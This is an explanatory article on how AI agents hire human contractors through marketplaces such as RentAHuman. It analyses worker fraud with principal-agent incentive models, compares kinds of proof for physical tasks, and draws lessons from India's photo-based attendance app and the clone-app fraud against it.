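# Verifying work and preventing fraud when an AI agent employs human contractors

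## How AI agents hire people, and what can go wrong

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that takes actions as well as producing text. It can search, send messages, fill in forms and, if someone gives it access to an account, spend money. Since early 2026, online marketplaces have let agents hire people for physical tasks, such as collecting a parcel or photographing a shop front. The agent cannot visit the place where the work is done, so most of its information about the result comes from the person it is paying.

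RentAHuman is the best documented of the marketplaces where AI agents hire people. One early listing there asked for someone to collect a registered package from a downtown post office, according to The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*. Landes's *Rent-a-Human* describes what seems to be the same job, which offered $40 and drew 30 applicants, but nobody completed it.

If the job had gone through, it would have run roughly like this. The agent writes the task, names the post office, sets the price and states what evidence it wants, such as a photo of the parcel with its label showing. People nearby apply and the agent picks one. It pays the $40 into escrow, meaning that a third party (here, the platform) holds the money until a stated condition is met. The person collects the parcel, takes it to the address in the listing and uploads the photo. The agent, which never sees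 the parcel itself, compares the photo with its instructions and approves the work if they match. The platform then releases the $40.

In this example, the AI employer is the agent that posts the task, judges the result and pays. The worker is the person at the counter. The deployer is the person or company that runs the agent and whose $40 it spends. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), a legal commentary, describes the usual agent on the site as working for a company or a developer. The platform lists the job and holds the money.

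Below, "agent" always means the AI software. In economics, the principal hires and the agent does the work, so an economist would call the software the principal and the human contractor the agent.

### RentAHuman

The site opened in February 2026. Requesters can reach it through a web page, an API (an interface that lets one program send commands to another), or the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. API Evangelist's *Rentahuman*, an entry in a catalogue of APIs, lists what an agent can do without using the web page: search profiles, post a "bounty" (the site's word for a paid task), message applicants, book a worker, and fund the escrow by card or in a dollar-linked cryptocurrency. Wallet controls let the deployer limit what the agent spends.

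RentAHuman's front page, *Hire humans for any task*, divides a job into four stages. At the prompt stage, the requester sets the task, the location and the proof it needs. At the match stage, it chooses a worker or lets an AI agent choose. At the proof stage, the requester, rather than the platform, checks the evidence against the task. At the payment stage, the requester approves the work and releases the money, which the platform holds in escrow.

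By the company's own count, the site had more than 787,000 profiles late in 2026, but a profile doesn't necessarily represent a person waiting for work. Landes noted that when the site claimed over 70,000 sign-ups, researchers could find only 83 visible profiles.

The task counts should be read with similar caution. Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Rentahuman* reported just under 11,000 open tasks in February. On 20 February the homepage showed 12,049 "total bounties". For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) downloaded every bounty that the public interface returned that day and got 303. Those 303 listings had 12,049 places for workers in total, since a single listing can have 500 places for people to follow a social media account. So the site probably had a few hundred live listings at the time, at a median price of $25 per worker.

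Few of those places were filled, but it is hard to say how few because Mehta and Deshkumar give conflicting figures. They write in one passage that 97.4% of the bounties were filled or partly filled, but in a table they give the filled places as 0.8% of those on offer. The first figure is very hard to believe, because their own breakdown by status lists 168 bounties as still open and 50 as cancelled.

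The parcel job isn't typical either. In February, 91.7% of the bounties allowed remote work. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 task listings from 31 May, all but one of them from RentAHuman, and found that 48.5% required the worker to act in the physical world. Some of the physical work is publicity. Futurism's *Liberation Day* described holding a sign in a public place as the site's go-to gig, and the site as looking more like a venue for marketing stunts than a labour market.

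### Is an AI really doing the hiring?

Mostly not, as far as anyone can tell. The two studies approach the matter differently, and neither of their measures settles it.

Mehta and Deshkumar classified 303 RentAHuman bounties by posting channel, using an identifier that the server attaches to each poster according to how they logged in. They found that 47 bounties came through MCP and 52 through the API, for a total of 99, or 32.7%. They treat this share as a lower bound on automated posting, because software that drives an ordinary browser looks like a web user. But the share could just as well overstate the number of bounties posted by AI employers, because anyone with a key can post through the API by hand or with a short script, and a person may be approving every step of an MCP session.

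Some of the bounties showed signs of automated posting. The busiest MCP account posted 20 bounties with a median gap of 28 seconds. One group of listings asked workers to phone a public institution, confirm its opening hours and submit the answer to a web address. Some of those addresses pointed to 127.0.0.1, which every computer uses to refer to itself, so a worker's answer would have gone only to their own machine. It looks very much as if software wrote those listings and nobody checked them. But a script filling in a template could produce all of this without an AI agent deciding anything. The sample is also concentrated, with five accounts posting 49 of the 99 bounties.

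YeckehZaare used the label the platform shows for each requester. Of the 779 listings in May, 676 were labelled "human", 72 were labelled as an agent or bot, and 31 were labelled "other". Users or platforms assign these labels, and nobody verifies them. The 72 agent or bot listings came from only 20 displayed names. Of these listings, 75.0% required physical action, compared with 44.7% of the human-labelled ones. One would expect this difference, since AI agents can't do physical work themselves, but YeckehZaare treats it as unconfirmed. With so few posters, it could easily come from one or two projects.

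The two studies measure different things, so their figures, a third of listings in February and a tenth in May, don't show that AI hiring fell. In February, the platform's label for employer type read "human" for 300 of the 303 bounties, including all 99 that had come through the API or MCP, so workers could not use it to find out what sort of employer they had.

*Hire a human*, an El País article (Pérez Colomé, 2026), quotes the company's founder, Alexander Liteplo, as saying in October that most listings come from "humans who run or use agents". He told the paper that the company distinguishes humans from agents by how users identify themselves, so his claim rests on the same unverified labels. The claim goes against his commercial interest, which is some reason to believe it. The article also describes a worker who stood in a Budapest square for two hours, for $70, holding a sign that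 read "An AI hired me for this job". Peter Weiler, an artist who wanted to try the site, had offered the money.

The German newspaper Die Zeit published the harshest account of the early months, the journalist Eva Wolfangel's investigation of the supposed hirings. Artificial Studio's *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026) retells her findings in English. It is a blog post by a company that sells AI image and video tools, and it ends by advertising them. According to the post, Wolfangel spoke to three people who had publicly said that a bot named Memeothy hired them through RentAHuman. All three admitted that they had approached the bot themselves, and the dealings took place in direct messages on X, not on the platform. Also according to the post, a researcher named Christopher Helm found the site's internal data open to anyone. Of the 500,000 profiles he downloaded in February,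 more than 400,000 were duplicates, and every profile showed zero under "Total Bookings".

Artificial Studio concludes from this that no job had ever been completed. That may go too far, because RentAHuman's interface treats bookings and bounties separately, so a zero for one may not include the other. Still, Mehta and Deshkumar's February download points in a similar direction, since 35 of the 37 bounties marked "completed" showed no worker hired. By October, some jobs had really been completed. Besides the Budapest sign, one listing, which gave no reason for the task, paid someone in Porto €9 to walk in slow circles in front of the city hall for ten minutes and film it.

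The agent's own log would settle the question by showing what the deployer asked for, whether the agent chose to hire a person, and who checked the proof before payment. Public listings contain none of this. For verification, it matters most who checked the proof. A deployer who tells an agent to get a parcel can easily see whether it has arrived. Verification becomes a serious problem when software judges the work and no person nearby ever sees the result. Few documented cases clearly fit that description, so arguments about how such an employer should behave have to rely on contract theory and on studies of human employers who buy work at a distance.

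### The ways a job can fail

"The worker cheated" can describe several events, which call for different remedies. The classification below comes from reasoning about the parcel job, not from counted cases. Public listings show what requesters ask for, but neither study had access to what workers then sent in.

- No-show. The worker takes the job and never goes to the post office. No photo arrives, the deadline passes, and the escrowed $40 can go back. The AI employer has lost time, and perhaps the parcel, if the post office returns it to the sender.
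- Partial work. The worker collects the parcel but delivers it a day late, or leaves it with a neighbour. The photo may be perfectly genuine and still leave out the part that went wrong.
- False proof. The worker submits evidence of something that did not happen, such as an old photo, a picture of another parcel or a generated image.
- Advance taken and worker gone. The AI employer releases money before the work, for instance to cover a customs charge, and the worker stops answering. Goods can play the same role as cash. A worker who collects a $500 parcel and keeps it has taken an advance that a $40 escrow does nothing to secure.
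- Work passed to someone else. The worker whom the agent chose sends a cousin. The parcel may well arrive. But whatever the AI employer checked beforehand, such as a verified profile or a good record, belonged to a different person.
- Employer does not pay. The worker delivers the parcel and sends honest proof, and the AI employer rejects it, ignores it or closes the listing. One of the authors of the February study did a small task on the site, sent a screenshot as proof and received neither an acceptance nor any money.

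These failures differ most in how visible they are to the AI employer. It can easily spot a no-show, and a few unanswered messages will reveal that a worker has run off with an advance. But false proof and undisclosed substitutions look like success if they work. Economists call conduct that the employer cannot observe directly *hidden action*. It is the source of moral hazard, the temptation to take less care when somebody else bears the consequences. Complaints from AI employers would therefore capture no-shows fairly well but miss most of the successful fakes.

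A remedy for one problem may also fail to address another, or make it worse. A deadline and a replacement worker deal with a no-show but not with a forged photo. Holding back all money until the end protects the AI employer from a worker who disappears, but the worker then has to pay the customs charge and trust a program to reimburse it. An AI employer that examines photos more strictly will reject some honest ones and so fail to pay some people who did the job.

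### What is different about an employer made of software

A human employer who doubts the photo can drive over and look, but an AI employer depends on other sources for everything it learns about the parcel. These include the worker, a second worker hired to inspect the first one's work, the post office's tracking page, and a doorbell camera if the recipient has one and shares the footage. The second worker also reports by photo, and may also be lying or may know the first. Some of these sources have no stake in the $40, so their evidence is more useful than another photo from the worker who wants to be paid.

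A person in Toronto who hires someone in Porto over the internet is also unlikely to visit in person, and sees about as much of the job as an AI agent would. Evidence about human clients of remote workers should apply to AI employers fairly well, and better than evidence about supervisors who work on site.

The second difference is that an AI agent is not a legal person, so it can't sue a worker who keeps the parcel, and a worker can't sue it for wages. Any claim has to be between the worker and the deployer, or between one of them and the platform. But the worker may not know who the deployer is. One MCP account in the February data posted under three different display names.

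An AI employer can check on a job more persistently than most human clients would. A human client's time costs money, and few people would spend an evening chasing a $40 errand. An AI agent can read every message when it comes in, ask for a second photo within seconds, and do this at any hour for hundreds of jobs at once. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* recounts how an agent called Adi offered the WIRED reporter Reece Rogers $110 to deliver flowers and marketing materials to the AI company Anthropic. When he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours and then an email. Rogers was repelled, so this persistence may drive away people who would have done the work. The agent also still relies on the worker for answers. Asking for five photos of the parcel instead of one makes faking them more laborious, but whether that is enough to prevent fraud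 depends on what the worker stands to gain.

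## When cheating pays: the incentive problem in one formula

Before hiring, an AI employer may not be able to tell which applicants are competent and honest, or which live near the post office. Economists call this *hidden information*. After hiring, it may not see what the contractor does, which is called *hidden action*. Rasmusen's textbook chapter *Moral Hazard* (2005) treats hidden action as one kind of asymmetric information, in which one player knows something that another doesn't.

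The distinction matters because the remedies differ. An identity check or a reference might screen out a crook, but it does nothing about an ordinary person who took the job in good faith and then, on a wet afternoon, is tempted to send an old photo of a parcel instead of going out. Her decision depends on how her pay is tied to the evidence she sends. Economists developed this theory for human employers, but it should also apply to AI employers because it depends on what the employer can observe and what it can withhold.

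### Paying for an imperfect signal

*Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) models a worker who privately chooses how much effort to make and an employer who sees only the result, which also depends on luck. If the employer could see the effort, it could pay for the right action and penalise any other. Since it can't, it has to pay more for good results than for bad ones, so the worker's pay depends partly on luck. If she dislikes risk, she and the employer are jointly worse off than if effort were visible.

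Holmstrom then showed that making pay depend on a further signal, such as a supervisor's report, helps if and only if the signal is informative, meaning that it provides information about the worker's action that the result alone does not. Tying pay to an uninformative signal adds random variation to the worker's wage without giving her any more reason to work. But if some readings of the signal are more likely when she makes an effort, the employer can shift a little pay towards those readings and away from the others, leaving average pay unchanged. Effort then earns more, and if the shift is small enough, the extra risk is negligible compared with the gain in incentives. So even a very noisy signal has some value if it costs nothing to collect, though Holmstrom's result doesn't show how much.

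One of his examples is a machine repairman whose effort affects how long the machine will run, though a component outside the repairman's control can also fail. The employer does better if it finds out which part broke and pays the repairman more when it was the one he couldn't control. Similarly, an AI employer should check the post office's tracking page before penalising a worker who came back without the parcel, because the parcel may never have arrived there.

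In Holmstrom's model the employer at least sees the final result, but an AI employer may not learn for days whether the parcel reached anyone, so it has to rely almost entirely on the photo. The photo can be inconclusive, but it must look right more often when the worker did the job than when she didn't.

### Checking only some of the claims

Suppose the agent can pay for better evidence, say by sending a second worker to look. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) studies checks that cost money but always reveal the truth. In its model, one party has an income that only he can see, and he owes the other party a payment that should depend on it. When nobody checks, he will report whatever income makes his payment smallest, so the payment must be the same in every unchecked case. The resulting contract looks like ordinary debt. The borrower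 either pays a fixed sum without an audit, or declares that he can't pay and goes through an expensive one.

Townsend's borrower hides a fact about his income rather than a lack of effort, but in both cases the claims worth auditing are the ones that cost the other side money. In the parcel job, that claim is "I delivered it", and nearly everyone who wants the $40 will make it. Auditing every such claim would mean paying for a second errand each time.

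Townsend showed with a simple example that random audits can work better than audits that are certain to happen, because the threat of an audit keeps people honest even when fewer take place. Both sides have to know the odds, so he imagines setting them with something like an urn whose contents both understand.

Holmstrom takes the idea to its limit, where an arbitrarily low chance of being checked is enough to deter cheating if the check is precise enough and penalties can be high. In their dictionary survey *law, public enforcement of*, Polinsky and Shavell (2008) trace the same reasoning in criminal law to Gary Becker, who pointed out that a state can raise the fine, inspect less often and deter just as many people. But a fine can't exceed what the offender owns. An AI employer's penalties have a much lower limit, since it can usually withhold only $40 and a good review.

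### The incentive condition

This section uses a simplified model, made up for the purpose, to estimate how good the checking has to be for a $40 job. Apart from the payment, the dollar figures are guesses about an ordinary errand.

- w is the payment, $40.
- e is what it costs the worker to do the task, in time, fares and trouble. Call it $25.
- f is what it costs her to fake the proof, say $2.
- d is the detection rate, the probability that the employer rejects false proof.
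- r is the false rejection rate, the probability that the employer rejects honest work. Call it 5%.
- V is the value of the future work she loses if the employer rejects her proof. For someone who will never use the site again it is zero. For someone with a good record it might be $60.

Suppose that the employer pays only if it approves the proof. An honest worker gets w with probability 1 − r, loses V with probability r, and bears the cost e either way. She expects

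(1 − r)w − rV − e.

A cheat gets w with probability 1 − d, loses V with probability d, and spends only f. She expects

(1 − d)w − dV − f.

Honesty pays when the honest worker's total is at least as large as the cheat's. Subtract (1 − d)w from both sides, add dV and e to both, and what remains is the incentive condition:

(d − r)(w + V) ≥ e − f.

The right side is the value of the effort that cheating saves, here $23. On the left, w + V is what the worker stands to lose, and d − r is how much more likely she is to lose it if she cheats than if she does the work. An employer that rejects half of all work at random has d = r = 0.5, so the left side is zero and workers have no reason to be honest, even though they all fear rejection.

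For a one-off worker, the condition is (d − 0.05) × 40 ≥ 23, so the employer must catch at least 62.5% of fakes. If the worker also stands to lose $60 of future work, the employer needs to catch only 28%.

If the employer pays in advance, the worker keeps the $40 whatever happens. The payment w appears in both totals and cancels out, leaving

(d − r)V ≥ e − f.

With V = 0, the left side is zero however good the checking is, so a one-off worker always gains by cheating. If the agent pays half in advance, she risks $20 by cheating but saves $23 of effort, so she still gains even if the checker is perfect.

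| When the employer pays | Detection rate needed, no future work | Detection rate needed, $60 of future work |
|---|---|---|
| All on approval | 62.5% | 28% |
| Half in advance | No rate is high enough | 34% |
| All in advance | No rate is high enough | 43% |

A worker who takes an advance and disappears without producing even a fake saves the whole $25 but is certain to lose V, so a worker will stay only if V is above about $26.

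The same arithmetic gives the cost of Townsend's random checks. Suppose a second worker's visit costs $20, exposes every fake and clears every honest job, and the employer approves all other claims without checking them. Then d is the share of jobs the employer inspects, and r is zero. The employer must inspect 57.5% of one-off jobs, at an average cost of $11.50 per job. If workers have $60 of future work to lose, inspecting 23% is enough, at $4.60 per job.

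Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, derive the same condition for a would-be thief, with a fine in place of w + V and the loot in place of e − f. In their model, wrongly punishing an innocent person weakens deterrence exactly as much as letting a guilty person go. So if the AI employer's false rejection rate rises by ten percentage points, its detection rate must also rise by ten points to keep deterrence the same.

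### Does an honest worker still want the job?

A worker has to prefer honesty to cheating, but she also has to prefer the job to staying at home. At a 5% false rejection rate, the one-off worker expects 0.95 × 40 − 25 = $13, so she will take it. The worker with the $60 record expects only $10, because every job carries a small risk that a mistaken rejection will spoil the record. (A successful job may also improve it, which the model leaves out.)

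A strict employer who checks work carelessly drives away the better-established workers first, even though they need the least checking. The worker with the good record drops out when false rejections reach 15%, while the one-off worker stays until they reach 37.5%. Polinsky and Shavell note a similar effect in law, where mistaken convictions discourage people from taking part in useful activities.

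An applicant who lives in another city and can't collect the parcel can only choose between faking the work and doing nothing. She will send a fake as long as (1 − d)w − dV − f is above zero. To deter her, the employer must catch more than 95% of fakes if she has no record to lose, or more than 38% if she has the $60 record. So a detection rate of 62.5% might keep a local worker honest and still attract a stream of people who never meant to go. This is again a problem of hidden information, and it is much cheaper to screen such people out at the hiring stage than to deter them with more checks afterwards.

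### What each remedy changes

Authenticated photos, which carry signed data about the device that took them, should make fakes more expensive and easier to detect, raising both f and d. Raising f alone from $2 to $12 lowers the detection rate needed to deter a one-off worker from 62.5% to 37.5%. If faking costs her as much as doing the errand, she has no reason to fake, even if the employer rejects fakes no more often than honest photos.

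Escrow puts w at stake, which moves a job from the bottom row of the table to the top one. A deposit from the worker would also add to the stake. But escrow has no effect on d, so if nobody can tell a good photo from a bad one, it only delays the cheat's payment.

Reputation raises V only if a rejected worker really loses future jobs. If workers can easily drop a bad record and return under a new name, V falls back towards zero. Raising the price also helps, since an $80 errand needs a detection rate of only about 34% to deter a one-off worker, but the employer then pays an extra $40 on every honest job too.

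None of these remedies is enough to deter theft. A worker who keeps a $500 parcel can lose at most $100, the $40 plus her record, worth $60, so she comes out ahead even if she is certain to be caught.

### Paying for the photo buys the photo

So far the task has been all or nothing. Real errands have several parts, and the employer can usually measure only some of them.

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with the example of teachers paid by their pupils' test scores. They may work harder, but they may also drop whatever the tests miss, such as curiosity and writing, and some will cheat. The paper describes a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 having given her geography class answers to the statewide tests to improve her own rating.

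Their formal example is a building contractor who divides his time between finishing on schedule, which the homeowner can measure, and working carefully, which she can't. An hour of either is equally hard for him. If she offers a bonus for punctuality, an hour spent on speed earns him more than an hour spent on care, so he puts all his effort into speed. If careless work is worthless to her, the bonus makes the whole job worthless. With a flat wage, he has no reason to favour either and will divide his time as she asks. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a flat wage is best in this case, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

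An AI employer often measures work by a photo. YeckehZaare found that employers asked for a photo in 37.1% of the 779 listings and written confirmation in 57.8%, but evidence of where the worker had been in only 10.7%.

The incentive condition shows why partial work is hard to deter with a photo. A worker who leaves the parcel with a neighbour instead of climbing to the fourth floor can still send a genuine photo of the label, and the employer will reject it no more often than a photo from someone who made the climb. For this kind of shirking, d equals r, so the left side of the condition is zero, and raising the pay or the value of the worker's record doesn't change that.

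The agent could instead pay a flat wage, as in the contractor example, but only in some cases. The argument for a flat wage assumes that people will willingly do a certain amount of work without any incentive. Paying a stranger unconditionally amounts to paying in advance, and judging by the table, that is unlikely to work when the agent will never hire them again. A flat wage makes more sense for a courier the agent uses every week.

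Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend sorting tasks into jobs by how easy they are to measure, and giving strong incentives only in the jobs where measurement is good. Photographing a shop front is well suited to payment per photo, since the photo is what the employer wants, but payment per delivery is less suitable for a fragile parcel because careful handling is harder to measure.

### Where the model is too simple

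The model treats workers as risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about the average payoff. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that incentive problems remain even with such workers when the benefit of the work is too hard to observe. Harris and Raviv (1979) found that there is nothing to gain from monitoring a risk-neutral worker. The usual solution is to have her pay the employer a fixed sum and keep whatever the work produces, which gives her every reason to do it well. But that requires an outcome that both sides can see and the worker can own, and a courier can't own the benefit of somebody else's parcel arriving.

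Rizzolli and Stanca prove that if workers do dislike risk, false rejections do more damage than missed fakes. An honest worker who is wrongly rejected loses $25, whereas a cheat who slips through only gains money. Risk aversion can lower the detection rate the employer needs when false rejections are rare, and raise it when they are common. Take a one-off worker who has $100 and logarithmic utility, meaning that the value of an extra dollar to her is inversely proportional to how much she already has. When the false rejection rate is 5%, cheating is the bigger gamble, and the employer needs to catch only 59.5% of fakes, compared with 62.5% for a risk-neutral worker. When the rate is 25%, honest work is a gamble too, and the employer needs to catch 84.5% instead of 82.5%.

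The model also treats d as known to everyone. In practice, workers respond to the detection rate they believe in, and someone doing her first job has little evidence for estimating it. An employer that catches 80% of fakes will still receive plenty of them if workers think it catches 20%. It could announce its inspection rate, but workers would have to believe the announcement. Repeat cheats may know the detection rate better than honest newcomers do, because they can send a few fakes and see which get through.

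The value of d also depends on how much effort a cheat puts into the fake. Suppose the employer catches 90% of fakes that cost $2 to make but only 35% of those that cost $10. A one-off cheat then earns an average of $2 with the cheaper fakes and $16 with the better ones, compared with $13 for honest work. An employer that tested its checker only on the cheaper fakes would think it had solved the problem. The condition has to hold for the most profitable fake available, which gets cheaper to make as image tools improve.

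Finally, the worker in the model has no conscience. Many people do, and Rizzolli and Stanca offer some evidence of how much it restrains them. They had 192 students in Milan play a game in which each could take €10 from another student, at the risk of a €10 fine. When every thief and no honest player was fined, stealing and not stealing had the same payoff, and 29% stole. When half the thieves escaped the fine, stealing was worth €5 more on average, and 81% of the same group stole. When every thief was fined but so were half the honest players, 87% stole. In the versions where stealing had the higher payoff, 6% to 25% of players still refrained.

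One can add this to the condition as a term h, the amount a worker would give up to avoid feeling like a cheat:

(d − r)(w + V) + h ≥ e − f.

If h is $10, the detection rate needed for a one-off worker drops from 62.5% to 37.5%. But h varies from person to person, and in Milan it was too small to stop most players from cheating for €5. Those players were students who knew the money came from another student. Only experiments can show how much of that restraint remains when the loser is a piece of software.

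## What counts as proof of a physical task, and how it is faked

The detection rate in the incentive condition depends on what the AI employer asks the worker to send. If any photo of a parcel will do, she can send one from last week, and the employer gains little by studying it closely. Proof of completion, meaning whatever the worker submits to show that she did the task, can establish up to four things:

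- Presence: someone was at the right place at the right time.
- Action: someone did what the task required, such as handing over the parcel.
- Result: the outcome is what the employer wanted. The recipient has the parcel and it isn't broken.
- Identity: the person who did the task is the worker the employer chose.

A job can meet some of these and fail others. If the worker's cousin delivers the parcel, only the identity is wrong. If the worker carries the parcel to the right door, photographs it and takes it home, she was present, but the recipient doesn't have the parcel.

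The table compares five common kinds of proof for the parcel job, assuming all the proof is genuine. Better fraud detection would therefore not fill any of the gaps.

| Proof | Presence | Action | Result | Identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of the parcel at the door | Yes, if the door is recognisable | Only by inference | Only at that moment | No |
| Unbroken video from post office to handover | Yes | Yes | Until the recording stops | Only if it shows her face |
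| GPS record | A phone was there | No | No | No |
| Post office receipt | At the counter only | Collection, not delivery | No | Only if the clerk checked and recorded it |
| Recipient's confirmation | Yes | Delivery | Yes, including damage | Only if the recipient knows whom to expect |

The GPS record proves the least. A phone's position is usually accurate to within several metres outdoors and less accurate indoors, so it can't show whether a worker went up to the fourth floor or stayed on the pavement.

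The receipt comes from someone with no stake in the $40, and the AI employer may be able to check it against the post office's tracking page. But the receipt is evidence for only the first half of the job.

The recipient's confirmation covers more of the task than any other proof and takes one text message. But it depends on the recipient's honesty, and the recipient might be a friend of the worker or might deny receiving anything in the hope of a refund. The employer should get the recipient's phone number from the deployer or the sender, not from the worker, who could give a friend's number.

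### When nobody can see the result

Suppose the AI employer manages a rented flat and hires a plumber to replace a leaking pipe joint behind the bathroom wall. She has to open the wall, fit the new joint, then close and paint the wall. Afterwards she sends a photo of a smooth wall, a location record showing three hours in the building, and a receipt for a $12 joint. The tenant confirms that someone came and made a lot of noise.

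All of this could be genuine even if the old joint is still in the wall. Economists call services like this *credence goods* because the buyer may be unable to judge their quality even after paying.

When a plumber's work will end up behind a wall, the employer has to ask for proof while it is still visible, because photos of the finished wall won't show it. This is why building inspectors in many places look at pipes and wiring before the builder covers them. The plumber could photograph the new joint with the wall open, but that joint might be in another house. A short video that moves without a cut from the joint to something recognisable in the bathroom would be better.

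The employer can also ask for a test. The plumber fills the pipe, shuts the valve and films a pressure gauge, then films it again half an hour later. If the joint leaks, the reading drops. The test checks the repair directly, so the employer needn't care as much how she spent the three hours.

A photo of a clean kitchen is weak evidence that anyone cleaned it, because it may have been clean already. The employer also needs a photo taken before the job. Even then, the photos can't show whether the cleaner disinfected the worktop or only wiped it. Food factories test surfaces with swabs that react to traces of organic matter, but a cleaner who swabs her own work can choose the cleanest spot. To prevent this, the employer would have to wait until she says she has finished and then choose the spot.

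### What employers ask for, and what it costs the worker

YeckehZaare's audit gives the most direct evidence of what requesters on these marketplaces ask for. It covers 779 listings, left from 981 after YeckehZaare removed promotional posts, offers of services and records that asked nobody to do anything. Two coders independently marked whether each listing asked for each of 11 kinds of evidence, for repeated checks, and for action in the physical world. A third person settled their disagreements.

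Proof of identity was the most common request after written confirmation and photos, appearing in 30.9% of the listings. Video appeared in 26.6%, and evidence of a purchase or payment in 10.3%. Although 378 listings required physical action, only 83 of the 779 called for location proof, so at least 78% of the physical tasks required no evidence of where the worker had been. An earlier round of coding put location proof at 25.9% of all 981 listings because it confused doing a task at a location with proving that the worker had been there.

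These figures describe requests, not what workers submitted, and 404 of the listings had already been cancelled.

The audit is mainly about *proof burden*, the demands that proving a task places on the worker. The posted price doesn't show these demands. A worker may have to reveal her name or location, post from her own social media account, or be available again later for another check. Some listings required workers to travel just to photograph the result of a job they could otherwise have done from home.

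YeckehZaare scored each listing from 0 to 5, and 56.2% scored 4 or 5, which the audit defines as severe. Delivery errands were among the categories with the largest share of severe scores. But the researchers chose the scale without asking workers how much they minded each request. A listing's requirements may also be part of the job itself, so the scores don't isolate the extra effort that proof adds.

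The cost of proof also matters for fraud. Let *p* be what an extra piece of proof costs an honest worker, and *g* what it costs a cheat to fake it. The incentive condition becomes

(d − r)(w + V) ≥ (e + p) − (f + g).

Suppose, again with guessed figures, that a second photo costs the honest worker $1 in time, while a cheat can generate one for 10 cents. The detection rate needed to deter a one-off worker from cheating on the $40 job then rises from 62.5% to about 65%. Asking for the second photo therefore makes cheating more attractive unless it helps the employer catch at least two or three more fakes in every hundred.

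An unbroken video might cost the honest worker the equivalent of $3 in awkwardness and the cheat $15 in editing. The detection rate needed would then fall to 32.5%, but the honest worker's expected gain would fall from $13 to $10, and people who strongly dislike filming themselves in public would not apply.

The audit found photo requests in 56.9% of the listings that the platform labelled as coming from an agent or bot, compared with 35.1% of those labelled human. Requests for location proof were less common in the agent or bot listings (2.8%, compared with 11.7%). Severe scores were about equally common in both groups.

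YeckehZaare calls all of these comparisons exploratory, since the most striking one combined three features chosen after looking at the data. Also, half of the 72 agent-labelled listings came under a single displayed name. Without those listings, the share of the group asking for repeated checks drops from 38.9% to 8.3%, below the figure for human-labelled listings.

### India's attendance photos

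Listings can't show how photo proof fails, so the best evidence comes from human employers. The largest case here is India's rural public works programme, which offered each rural household up to 100 days of unskilled work a year under a law known as MGNREGA.

Since 2022, worksite supervisors have had to record attendance with an app, the National Mobile Monitoring System (NMMS). The supervisor photographs the workers at the start and end of the day, and the app attaches a time and location to each picture, according to *Two Photos or No Pay*, an opinion piece in The Wire by Chakradhar Buddha of the research group LibTech India.

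On 8 July 2025 the rural development ministry wrote to the states about misuse. According to Down To Earth's *Rural ministry backtracks on digital-first attendance system for MGNREGS workers*, its letter described at least seven kinds:

- photos that had nothing to do with the work
- photos taken in advance
- a recorded headcount that didn't match the number of people on site
- inconsistent records of workers' gender
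- the same photo on several attendance lists
- morning and afternoon photos that didn't match
- no afternoon photo at all

Most of these fakes are crude, and a person comparing the photo with the attendance list would notice many of them, but apparently nobody did this. Buddha writes that the app accepted a picture of a tree or a blank wall. The case is therefore strong evidence against collecting photos that nobody examines, and weaker evidence against photos in general. It also doesn't show how common misuse was, because the ministry's letter, as reported, lists the types without counting them.

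The app did enforce one rule, refusing to record a new day if the previous day's afternoon photo was missing. Users got round this by reinstalling the app, presumably because the record of the missing photo was on the phone. An AI employer should keep such records on its own server.

The ministry responded by bringing back human checkers. Village councils had to verify every photo, while blocks had to cross-check 20%, districts 10% and states 5%. State officials check the smallest share, though they are furthest from the worksite and presumably have the least reason to protect a local supervisor. Buddha adds that the ministry provided no extra staff.

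The ministry also tied pay more closely to the photos: a worker with one photo instead of two would get half a day's wage, and a worker with none would get nothing. Buddha objects that the scheme had paid people for the amount of work they completed, and a failed upload could now cost an honest worker half her wage. He reports that officials in the Nallamala forest, where the app is unreliable, stopped offering work altogether because they feared being liable for wages when it failed. In terms of the incentive condition, false rejections had become likely enough to eliminate the work.

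In March 2026 the government added face authentication, and on 1 July a new law, the VB-G RAM G Act, replaced MGNREGA. The app remained in use, and the fraud continued. One method was to use a clone app, which looks like the official one but lets the user submit stored photos. Officials in Kashmir had already reported people selling such apps, according to Brighter Kashmir's *Fake NMMS apps spark concern in Kashmir* (2025).

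The clearest description comes from Pandey's Hindi report for Jagran on the state of Uttar Pradesh, *Fake attendance through a clone app exposed in UP*. Sellers reportedly charged 1,000 rupees to mark 100 workers present, or about ten US cents per worker, and up to 5,000 rupees for more than 200 workers. A key to activate the app cost another 15,000 to 20,000 rupees. The user also needed a scheme employee's login and had to activate the phone through a more senior official's account. This suggests that insiders took part or were careless with their passwords.

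These are allegations, and some of the coverage repeats other coverage. *Attacking poor's rights while invoking Lord Ram*, in The New Indian Express, reports that an opposition politician relied on a screenshot of a press report when he attacked the government over the clone app.

An inspection in Bihar provides firmer evidence. On 18 October 2026, an official visited two worksites in one village council area and found nobody working at either. According to Raj (2026), in the Hindi ETV Bharat report *Workers' attendance marked with fake photos through an NMMS clone app*, the app had been showing 133 workers a day at one site since 11 October and 48 a day at the other since 15 October, a total of more than 1,200 days of work. The police opened a case against three people, but no court has ruled on it.

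Five days later the government launched an upgraded app. According to Daily Excelsior's *Chouhan launches upgraded NMMS app to curb fake attendance*, the app checks the phone's security, tests for a live face, and resists cloning. The government's system also flags repeated photos and holds back wages until someone verifies the entries.

It is too early to tell whether this works. In November, The Tribune's *How many sins will BJP commit in Ram's name* reported the opposition's claim that a similar case had surfaced in another district, but the fraud may have happened before the upgrade.

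The minister who launched the app also said that attendance doesn't automatically determine wages. Engineers measure the work on site, and the government calculates wages from their measurements. A photo of workers at a drain site is evidence that they were there and, with face authentication, of who they are, but only the engineer's measurement establishes that the drain exists.

The comparison with AI employers is imperfect because a supervisor in India photographs other people and can collude with officials to claim wages for workers who never came, while a courier on RentAHuman photographs her own work. But the courier has at least as much reason to send a false photo, and the AI employer can send a second worker to check, similar to the visit that exposed the Bihar case.

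### A generated doorstep and a false position

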